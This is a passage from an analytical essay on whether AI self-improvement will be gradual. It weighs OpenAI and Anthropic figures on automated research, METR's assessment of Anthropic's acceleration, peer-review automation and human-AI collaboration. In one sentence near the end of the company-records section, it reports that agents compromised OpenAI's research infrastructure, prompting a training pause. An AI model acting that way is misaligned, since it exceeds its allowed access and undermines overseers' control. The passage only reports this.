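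Good tests of open-ended work are also slow and expensive. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its pre-release assessment and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR did use Sunlight, a task in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. But one shadow evaluation takes six days to run and more days to grade, so evaluators with a deadline will tend to rely on tasks that a machine can score.

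### What the tests imply about self-improvement

The tests support Narayanan's claim that AI is better at verifiable research than at open-ended research, at least for models released up to the autumn of 2026. His second argument also depends on this gap lasting and on open-ended research being necessary for rapid progress. Kirgis and colleagues admit that such research may not be necessary, since companies might improve AI a great deal by working only on well-defined goals.

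In its November summary of an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. Anthropic had a chance to edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

Jaffe and Sherburn applied their trend to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. If TasteVal reflects research taste at the leading companies and the doubling every three months continues, the model's probability that better taste alone would set off runaway progress rises from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Those are large assumptions, since the fast trend covers less than a year and only eight tasks, all with quick feedback. The slower trend in final scores gives much less reason to expect such a change.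 The fast trend is the better guide if AI companies mostly need to reach good results sooner, and the slower one is better if they need results that their researchers would not have reached at all.

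## What AI companies' own records show

Narayanan predicted that in the near future, self-improvement would mostly bring gains a machine can measure, such as speed and efficiency. These gains should appear first inside AI companies, where researchers have stronger models than the public and far more computing power to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on their own research, and METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic this autumn.

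### What the companies are aiming for

OpenAI set its targets in autumn 2025. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI that could work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and more advanced automated researchers by March 2028, The Information reported. In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, OpenAI said it had reached the first target and was making strong progress towards the second. The 2028 system would still work under human supervision. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at about the same time.

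Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Both companies therefore have a commercial reason to report progress, and they choose what to measure.

### How OpenAI counts finished tasks

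In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's second *Research acceleration* report (18 November 2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models for users.

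For similar figures in September, OpenAI sorted tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It counted only tasks whose outcome could be established. If OpenAI applied the same rule in November, the new figures leave out much of the work that Narayanan calls open-ended, such as deciding whether a line of research is worth pursuing.

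The mix of tasks may also have changed. If researchers learn which tasks agents fail at and stop delegating them, the success rate rises even if the agents don't improve. If they instead delegate more ambitious tasks, the rate understates progress. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, so the second effect may well be larger.

These agents are still some way from working alone for days. In the six months before OpenAI announced its automated intern, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

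Narayanan's distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks doesn't explain very well the gap between 79% for watching training runs and 25% for writing inference code. Inference code seems easier to verify, because a machine can test whether it gives the right output and how fast it runs, while watching training runs partly involves noticing that something looks odd. Perhaps agents did worse at the code because it has to fit into such a large and unusual system that having a test is not enough.

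OpenAI also measures how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and by the November report this had reached $2,400. In the September post, OpenAI reported that agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Kahn describes this as more than three days of research output, but an agent that runs all night on a bad idea adds running time but nothing useful. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, although OpenAI had much more computing power by then.

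Very little of the text agents produced was high-level planning. This fits Narayanan's prediction, but the amount of text is a poor guide to who makes the decisions, because a decision to abandon a project may take only one sentence.

### How Anthropic counts Claude's share

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on the company's October securities filing. Anthropic's June essay gave a figure of more than 80% for May. Anthropic calculated the May figure by tracing the lines merged into its production code back to their author. This method missed some of Claude's lines, and some of the lines not attributed to Claude were auto-generated rather than written by a person. The company's leaders were already saying 90% or more at the time because they included scripts and experimental code. Some of the apparent rise since May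 may therefore come from a different way of counting.

The October filing also put daily code per engineer at more than 45 times its 2024 level, compared with eight times in the second quarter. If the two figures measure the same thing, code output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. The value of engineers' work is unlikely to have risen that much in the same period.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what the eightfold figure implies. If every line of code required a fixed amount of other work, faster coding could raise output only until the other work filled all of engineers' time. If other work had taken half their time, output could at most double, and an eightfold rise would require that it had taken no more than an eighth. Either AI has sped up the other work too, or engineers now write code that wasn't worth writing before. Anthropic gives examples of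 such code. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, so nobody would have done it by hand.

Anthropic's most direct measure of automation is the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and people still supervised it. Epoch AI found in its own tests that models tend to prefer their own output to better work by people. Deciding who led a project is different from judging its quality, but a model might still give Claude too much credit. If the rating method stayed the same, the increase is more believable than the 26% figure itself.

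Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, which came five months later, did so 64% of the time. With so few moments, each percentage is uncertain by about eight points. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would win roughly 42% of the time, and researchers presumably make good choices more often than bad ones. So the test shows that Claude's research judgement is improving, but it gives no reason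 to think Claude should take over from the researcher.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR saw this work more closely than any other outside organization. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

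METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
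|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

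The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) acknowledges that, from released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, it would be about 1.2 times without AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the change. But the pace of progress has nearly doubled before without automated research. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, around the time companies began to develop reasoning models, which work through a problem before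 answering. A new training method could have a similar effect again, so showing that AI is the cause requires evidence beyond the acceleration itself.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

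### How much faster people would have to work

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubled pace of progress implies a far larger change in researchers' work. She says models improve both because companies use more computing to train them and because researchers find better methods. If each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year and computing still contributes one, methods must now contribute three to double the total from two to four.

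Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that the rate of discovery R depends on labour L and experimental computing C as

R ∝ √(L × C).

If C stays on its old path, tripling R takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, then raises the estimate to about ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models.

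That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because others have reached very different answers by similar reasoning. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that AI let them produce four times as much. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about 40 times as much output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this and guessed that five times would be enough. If Anthropic's estimate was right, a 12-fold gain could not explain a doubled pace. Staff surveys can't settle the matter. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its size and framing.

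### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if automated research is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had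 met the acceleration threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's finding. The August report does weaken the suspicion that AI companies always exaggerate, because Anthropic's public wording on this point was more modest than its private analysis.

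### What the public can't test from outside

Company records cover models that nobody else can test, thousands of real tasks, computing budgets far larger than those of the shadow evaluations or TasteVal, and agents that a researcher checks on occasionally.

Outside testers can give people and models the same question, have experts grade the answers, and publish the work for others to check. A company, by contrast, mostly compares this month's tasks with last month's, and its staff may have changed what they ask for. OpenAI's and Anthropic's records would also be unlikely to reveal that agents produce dull or mistaken research papers, because an agent can complete every step its user asked for without producing useful research.

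The records support Narayanan's prediction about verifiable work, where the gains are large. They contain much less evidence about whether AI has better ideas. Anthropic thinks better ideas may matter less than he supposes. It argues in its essay that "eureka" moments, such as the invention of the transformer (the design behind today's language models), are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, Narayanan could be correct about which abilities improve and still be wrong that self-improvement will be slow to matter.

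### Whether this is the discontinuity

Narayanan made an exception for a discontinuity, but he did not say how fast progress would have to be to count as one. If Anthropic's pace doubles once and stays there, ten years of progress at the old rate will take five. If it doubles again every year, the company will make 14 years of progress at the old rate in the next three years (2 + 4 + 8). Only the first would fit fairly comfortably with his gradual transition.

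Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation of compounding gains predicts superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement. OpenAI is more cautious about its own figures. It expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time, and computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles shrink. One year of faster progress is too little to tell whether gains will keep compounding or these bottlenecks will slow them.

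People can still slow this work down, at least partly. After agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of possible hacking abilities, and Astra's share of the computing used for that kind of training fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the restriction hardly reduced the total amount of training.

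A sudden change inside an AI laboratory would not necessarily cause sudden change elsewhere. In its essay, Anthropic accepts that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, and expects the pace of change for most people to depend on such bottlenecks. Narayanan makes a similar argument, though he takes full self-improvement much less seriously than Anthropic does.

### Work left for researchers

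The share of research that Claude leads doesn't measure how many researchers Anthropic needs. Cotra assumes that the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, which would mean that automation has not yet replaced hiring. Anthropic also has reasons to keep employing people, because it has more ideas than it can pursue and human code review has become a bottleneck. But the company also thinks that 100 people with today's models can increasingly do the work of 1,000, and a firm with a fixed amount of work would need far fewer people.

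The records contain small signs of how the work is changing. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped the sessions and turned to other improvements, as Narayanan would predict. At Anthropic, one employee regretted the loss of small favours between colleagues. Claude is faster, the employee said, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

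Companies may also spend money on agents instead of people. At $2,400 a day, the median OpenAI researcher would use about $600,000 of AI over 250 working days. OpenAI's real cost is probably lower, since that figure is based on the prices it charges customers. Still, a manager can now choose between hiring another researcher and giving the current ones more agents. Beginners have the most to lose if managers choose agents, because many people enter the field by doing well-defined tasks under someone else's direction, and OpenAI set out to automate those tasks first.

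## Evaluation and peer review as researchers' work

Narayanan answered the question in his title by saying that AI will build more of the systems, while researchers evaluate them and decide what they should be like. He said that if the audience remembered only one thing from the talk, it should probably be this.

In the transcript in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argues that language models need many evaluations because they are general-purpose. A translation program needs tests of translation, but an agent that can do many kinds of work needs separate tests in law, journalism and every other field where people want to use it, and each improvement creates demand for more tests. Evaluation is hard to scale up because someone has to learn what good work looks like in each field. Building, by contrast, is largely verifiable, so he expects AI to take over more of it.

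He compared the change to the history of boats. In a rowing boat, the person who moves the boat also chooses the direction. Once engines powered the boats, people took specialised jobs on ships with complicated control panels, deciding where to go and how to get there. Narayanan thinks AI research is at an early stage of the same change, because the people who evaluate agents are already becoming a separate community from those who build them. Researchers now most admire deep technical knowledge of models, but he expects judgement to matter more for status, which he said would make many of them sad.

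The comparison shows how the work might change, but it also suggests there could be less of it. A Greek trireme needed about 170 oarsmen, while a large container ship carries vastly more with a crew of 20 to 25. Whether evaluation can employ most of the researchers who now build systems depends on how much evaluation people will pay for.

### Half of a conference

Narayanan suggested that "maybe around half" of the papers at a conference like ICML should be about evaluation, though he said he was just throwing a number out. At the very least, he wanted ICML to have a dedicated track for them, as NeurIPS does.

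He also said that half would be "orders of magnitude" more than the current share. Taken literally, that means at least a hundredfold increase, from a current share of 0.5% or less. ICML accepted 3,260 papers in 2025, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, so 0.5% would be about 16 papers. That is hard to believe given how many new benchmarks researchers produce. If the true share were 5%, half would be a tenfold increase, which is still radical. Narayanan gave no count, and any count would depend on whether it included papers that propose a new method and test it carefully.

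A dedicated track could easily fill up with new benchmarks, although Narayanan wants the field to rely on them less. NeurIPS has tried another way to make room for different work. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports that authors at NeurIPS 2026 chose a contribution type, and reviewers had to judge novelty relative to that type. This gives negative results and infrastructure a better chance of acceptance.

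Narayanan called thoughtful evaluation a form of alignment for the research community, and compared a community without it to a powerful ship with no rudder. But conferences such as ICML have little influence over which tests AI companies use. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that people now compare models mainly through press releases and company blog posts, where the developers choose which results to highlight. In 2025, 139 model releases highlighted 231 different benchmarks.

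### What benchmarks leave out

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best existing result on a benchmark. Narayanan explained that this is attractive because a paper that beats the previous best is probably good, so reviewers can judge it quickly. The drawback, he said, is that researchers search "under streetlights", looking only where a benchmark makes it easy to see.

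He cited *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026), a position paper on which he is the last of twelve authors. The paper borrows the idea of exaptation from biology, where it means a trait that evolved for one function and later became decisive for another. For example, bones that once worked the jaw became part of the mammalian middle ear. Ideas can change function too. Engineers developed graphics chips to draw images quickly, and they later made deep learning practical.

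Lotfi and colleagues argue that when publication and funding depend largely on benchmark scores, fewer ideas survive long enough to find a second use. They call this loss the "exaptation tax". One idea that did survive is the LSTM, a neural network that processes sequences, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. Most of the field then moved to other methods that did better on the benchmarks of the time, and the LSTM attracted little attention for a decade before it powered voice assistants.

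They think the tax matters more now because researchers are asking whether systems are safe, interpretable or aligned. Unlike judging whether a photograph contains a bird, answering these questions depends on standards that people have to work out together and still dispute. Researchers have shown, for instance, that several reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible. A safety benchmark might therefore speed up progress towards whichever definition of safety caught on first.

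Their remedies keep benchmarks. A conference could score papers separately for novelty and for benchmark results, and accept the best papers on each score. It could choose partly at random among papers of similar quality. It could also treat strong disagreement between reviewers as a possible sign that a paper challenges common assumptions.

Lotfi and colleagues accept the obvious objection that benchmarks have been extremely successful, but reply that benchmarks selected from ideas that stubborn researchers had kept alive despite poor scores. A harder objection to answer is that nobody can observe the discoveries that benchmarks prevented. The paper compares these discoveries to extinct species. Nobody knows which species would have proved essential, yet most people accept the case for conservation. That is a good reason to protect some unfashionable work, but it doesn't show how much to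 protect. The paper's examples are also of ideas that survived, so they are better evidence that benchmarks delay good ideas than that they eliminate them.

Benchmarks are also good at ranking models. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) cites evidence that when researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous image-recognition benchmarks, models' accuracy changed but their ranking did not. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) points out that random variation between training runs can be larger than the gains researchers report. These findings can both be true, because a benchmark can reliably separate a much better method from a worse one but be useless for detecting a tiny improvement.

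### Too many papers

Narayanan accepts that judging papers with less help from benchmarks will take much more resources, and says the community will have to provide them. Reviewers are already short of time. ICML had more than 24,000 submissions in 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions, also about double, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. Most reviewers are unpaid, and many are graduate students or other early-career researchers.

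The *Call for Papers* for AISTATS 2027, a machine learning and statistics conference, describes peer review as a conference's scarcest resource and says each submission takes several days of expert work. At three days each, ICML's 24,000 submissions would take 72,000 working days, or nearly 290 years for one person. ICML's chairs blame part of the load on "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme, which generative AI makes easier to produce (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*).

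All this work produces rather unreliable decisions. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary of the results, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and repeating the process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers.

Those two figures fit together. Suppose each committee accepts 25% of papers and they disagree on 25%. Then the first committee alone accepts 12.5% of all papers, which is half of its choices, and the second alone accepts another 12.5%. Two committees that drew lots would disagree on

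2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%

of papers. So the reviewers did better than a lottery, but their results were closer to a lottery than to perfect agreement.

### The case for AI reviewers

Narayanan called automated peer review "a trap". Reviewers influence what gets published, and therefore who gets jobs and what other people decide to work on. If AI systems made those judgements, he argued, people would essentially hand them control over the direction of research. He does want to automate the mundane parts of research so that people have more time for the parts that need judgement.

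The NeurIPS results weaken this argument somewhat by showing that much of reviewers' steering is random. But randomness also means that a good paper rejected by one conference may get into another. A paper with an independent 50% chance at each of three conferences gets into at least one 87.5% of the time. If every conference used the same model to review papers, and the model always gave the same verdict, half of such papers would never get in. Lotfi and colleagues similarly argue that when many human reviewers take the same shortcut, their mistakes no longer cancel out.

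There is good evidence that AI can help authors before reviewers see a paper. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which uses its Gemini models, comments on drafts. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports survey responses from ICML authors. Of the respondents with theoretical results, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% ran new experiments because of it. Authors who found the tool useless may have been less likely to answer, and Google staff co-wrote the announcement. Even so, without the tool, reviewers would have had to find those gaps themselves or would have missed them.

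Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the company GPTZero found more than 50 hallucinated claims in submissions to ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, and that several had got past multiple human reviewers. The article also describes a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews, in which the most consistent model gave identical scores on all ten attempts to only 56.5% of papers.

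The article treats that figure as a serious flaw, but ten identical scores in a row is a strict standard. A model that gave each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would meet it for only about 57% of papers. Two human committees would struggle to agree that often. However, the comparison favors the model, which only has to agree with itself and could give the same wrong score every time.

### What conferences have tried

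ICML tested some of this at the conference where Narayanan spoke. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) set out two policies. One banned language models from reviewing, and the other allowed limited uses, such as help with understanding a paper. The organisers assigned the policy at random for some papers and reviewers.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the choice of policy made almost no difference to decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer. But in an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. The two groups therefore probably behaved more alike than ICML intended, which would make any effect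 of the policies look smaller. The experiment also can't show what full automation would do, because neither policy allowed it.

It does show how hard a ban is to enforce. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 506 reviewers connected with them had broken the rules (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). If the survey is roughly right, many other reviewers broke the rules without being caught. A conference that forbids AI reviews may still receive them without knowing which ones they are.

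Several conferences in 2027 will use AI more openly while leaving decisions to people. AISTATS will give every submission an AI review that looks for factual errors. Human reviewers won't see it while they write their own reviews, so it can't influence their first opinion. AISTATS also limits authors to 12 submissions, or three if they have no accepted paper at a leading machine learning conference. ICLR will offer authors Google's tool but keep its comments from reviewers. CHI, a conference on how people use computers, will try AI tools in reviewing, with people responsible for the outcome (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*).

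FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, has loosened its rules for authors. It banned AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for it, according to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026). This may increase the number of papers, though the conference is also setting clearer limits on AI in reviewing.

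These arrangements are close to what Narayanan recommends, but they may not last if submissions keep doubling. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the code once output doubled. Tired peer reviewers who are given an AI report might similarly just agree with it.

### How much of evaluation resists automation

Narayanan said that evaluation is "very resistant to automation". The evidence supports this best for judgements about what matters. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers found many of the flaws that experts found but buried the serious ones among trivial ones, and a decision to accept a paper depends on telling them apart. Epoch AI also found that models prefer their own output to better human work. If AI reviewers share that preference, they may favour papers that AI wrote, which would pressure other researchers to use AI too.

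Designing evaluations also seems difficult for AI so far, since METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. But evaluators already automate much of their work. Narayanan's group used a language model to check agents' transcripts for rule violations, and OpenAI uses a classifier to judge whether its agents have finished their tasks. Even an ordinary benchmark automates evaluation, because people define success once and a machine then grades every new model.

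So evaluation also has decide, execute and deliver layers. People still have to choose what to measure and take responsibility for the verdict, while AI can run more of the tests in between. Evaluation could therefore grow to half of the field's publications without providing jobs for half of its people.

The argument about a trap would still apply if AI were good at reviewing. A much better AI reviewer would make people more tempted to hand over control, and Narayanan would presumably still object. His objection would then be about what people should want from science.

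### Understanding as the purpose of science

Narayanan thinks people who talk of "automating science" mistake science for mere problem-solving. He sees human understanding as central to why people do science. He predicted that as agents do more research, new tools and jobs will appear for extracting understanding from the agents' solutions.

A month after the talk, the mathematician Terence Tao made a more detailed case in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026). He asks readers to suppose that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, and asks what mathematicians want from a solution. It has to be correct and clearly explained, and other mathematicians have to absorb and use it. The best results eventually enter textbooks in a better form than the original. When proofs were scarce, finding one usually led to the rest. Now AI may produce proofs faster than people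 can check, explain or absorb them, so the number of solved problems is no longer a good measure of progress.

Tao also worries that AI may write too smoothly. In a human-written paper, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful step often shows where the difficulty was. A polished AI text can hide this and be "easy to read and hard to learn from".

He largely agrees with Narayanan on peer review. He thinks AI could filter out submissions with missing checks or incoherent explanations, but does not believe journals can do without human referees. He suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would treat a proof as incomplete if nobody can properly explain it, even when a computer has checked every step.

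In September, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms mathematics (Tao 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). That month, Tao's blog also published guest essays on why people outside mathematics should care about this. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know.

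Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, imagines an AI system designing an enormous fusion power plant based on principles nobody had thought of. A proof that the plant is safe would apply only to a mathematical model of it. Before approving construction, people would need to understand the model, the evidence for it and how wrong it might be. Sahai wants a "deployable intellectual reserve" of people who can study such breakthroughs, and expects this to require many more mathematicians.

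These essays mostly say what people ought to value, which is a poor guide to what institutions will pay for. Sahai discusses the possibility that AI systems could decide whether to build the plant, calls this "a serious position", and answers that human agency is fundamentally important. A government that urgently wants cheap electricity might disagree. An October report from the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, quoted by Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, says that people will remain essential for choosing questions, assessing AI's results and developing understanding, though an academy of mathematicians has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

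The history of anaesthetics suggests that institutions will pay more readily for evaluation than for understanding. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a complete explanation of how they work. Hospitals and regulators came to demand evidence that the drugs were safe and effective, but they didn't require that explanation. Cohn's argument is therefore the most useful of these to someone planning a career, because it gives customers a practical reason to pay for understanding. If people ask the wrong questions because they don't understand an AI system's answer, the mistakes will eventually cost them money.

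Journals could also create some demand by adopting Tao's rule, which would require authors to understand what they submit. But AI companies can publish without journals, as OpenAI did with its 722 manuscripts, so the rule would mainly affect academics, who need publications to get jobs.

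## How people perform and learn when they work with AI

Paying a person to steer AI is worthwhile only if that person improves the result. Narayanan ended his keynote by arguing that people who work with AI can stay ahead of AI working alone, and he described how he tries to do so himself.

### Why he thinks people can stay ahead

In the transcript in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan claims that learning and tools, not biology, limit people's performance at the vast majority of tasks. A time traveller from the ancient past would find people today superintelligent, although their brains are much the same. AI is another tool, so people can do more with a better AI system. He describes the future as a race between people who use AI and AI systems acting alone. In his vision of "co-superintelligence", the people who use AI win.

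In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for games such as chess, where a person with a computer can hardly improve on the computer's moves. They attribute this to the computer's speed, which they think matters in few other kinds of work. Mathematics may now be another exception, because OpenAI's agent found almost all of the company's October results from a single prompt, without a mathematician working with it.

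The time traveller example is also weaker evidence than it seems. Better telescopes or spreadsheets could only make people more capable, because such tools do nothing until someone uses them. There is a race only because AI agents can work without a user.

Weston and Foerster (2025), then at Meta, used the word seven months before Narayanan did. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, it refers to AI that helps people reach abilities beyond their current ones. They want researchers to build AI that is good at collaborating on AI research, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors, and propose new benchmarks and training data for that skill. They think this route to superintelligence would be faster and safer than AI improving itself alone.

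But they also expect AI to far surpass people at everything in the long run. They see collaboration as a way to reach superintelligence safely, while Narayanan hopes it will keep AI from getting ahead at all. The economist Glen Weyl's view of what superintelligence is comes closer to Narayanan's. Harvard University's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) describes a talk in which Weyl said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system.

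### What a person adds to the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest study of whether people and AI do better together, but it is now rather old. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and compared each combination of people and AI with whichever did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations.

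Results differed widely from the average depending on the task. According to MIT Sloan (2024), combinations of people and AI often fell short in decision-making tasks but showed promise in creative work. They also did well where people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person usually worsened results where the AI was better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Josh Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where an AI system alone was right 73% of the time and giving people the final say lowered accuracy.

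A human-AI combination can outperform people working alone and still count as a failure by this measure, so the study doesn't contradict Narayanan's claim that AI makes people more capable. But in the race he describes, people compete against AI acting alone, so the combination has to outperform AI alone too.

Simple arithmetic shows why that gets harder as AI improves. Suppose a person and an AI system both answer yes-or-no questions, and the person then decides whose answer to use. The AI is right with probability a and the person, independently, with probability h. When they disagree, the AI is right in a share

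a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + h(1 − a))

of cases. The person improves on the AI only by picking the right answer more often than that. If both are right 70% of the time, picking correctly in just over half of the disagreements is enough. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person must pick correctly in more than 79% of them, and if the AI is right 99% of the time, in about 98%. Someone who always defers to the AI does exactly as well as it does and adds nothing. The AI's own confidence may not help much, because Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were poor at telling their successes from their failures.

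The AI systems in those experiments were far weaker than today's. Stronger systems may be better partners in creative work, but in decision tasks they leave fewer errors for a person to correct.

People can still help if they make different mistakes from the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written patient cases. Groups that mixed several people with several AI models did best, because people's errors and the models' errors tended to cancel out. This is good evidence that human judgement can help even when AI is strong, but it is less clear that a hospital would pay several doctors to consider every case.

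In METR's pilot, people worked faster with a newer model. This supports Narayanan's point that better AI raises what people can do, but it can't show who would win his race. The way people use AI is also changing. In *From Co-Intelligence to Autonomous AI*, Ethan Mollick argues that the era of working with chatbots, which his earlier book described, is ending because agents now do more of the work on their own. A person who sees only the finished result has less chance to notice where the agent went wrong.

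### How much better anyone could do

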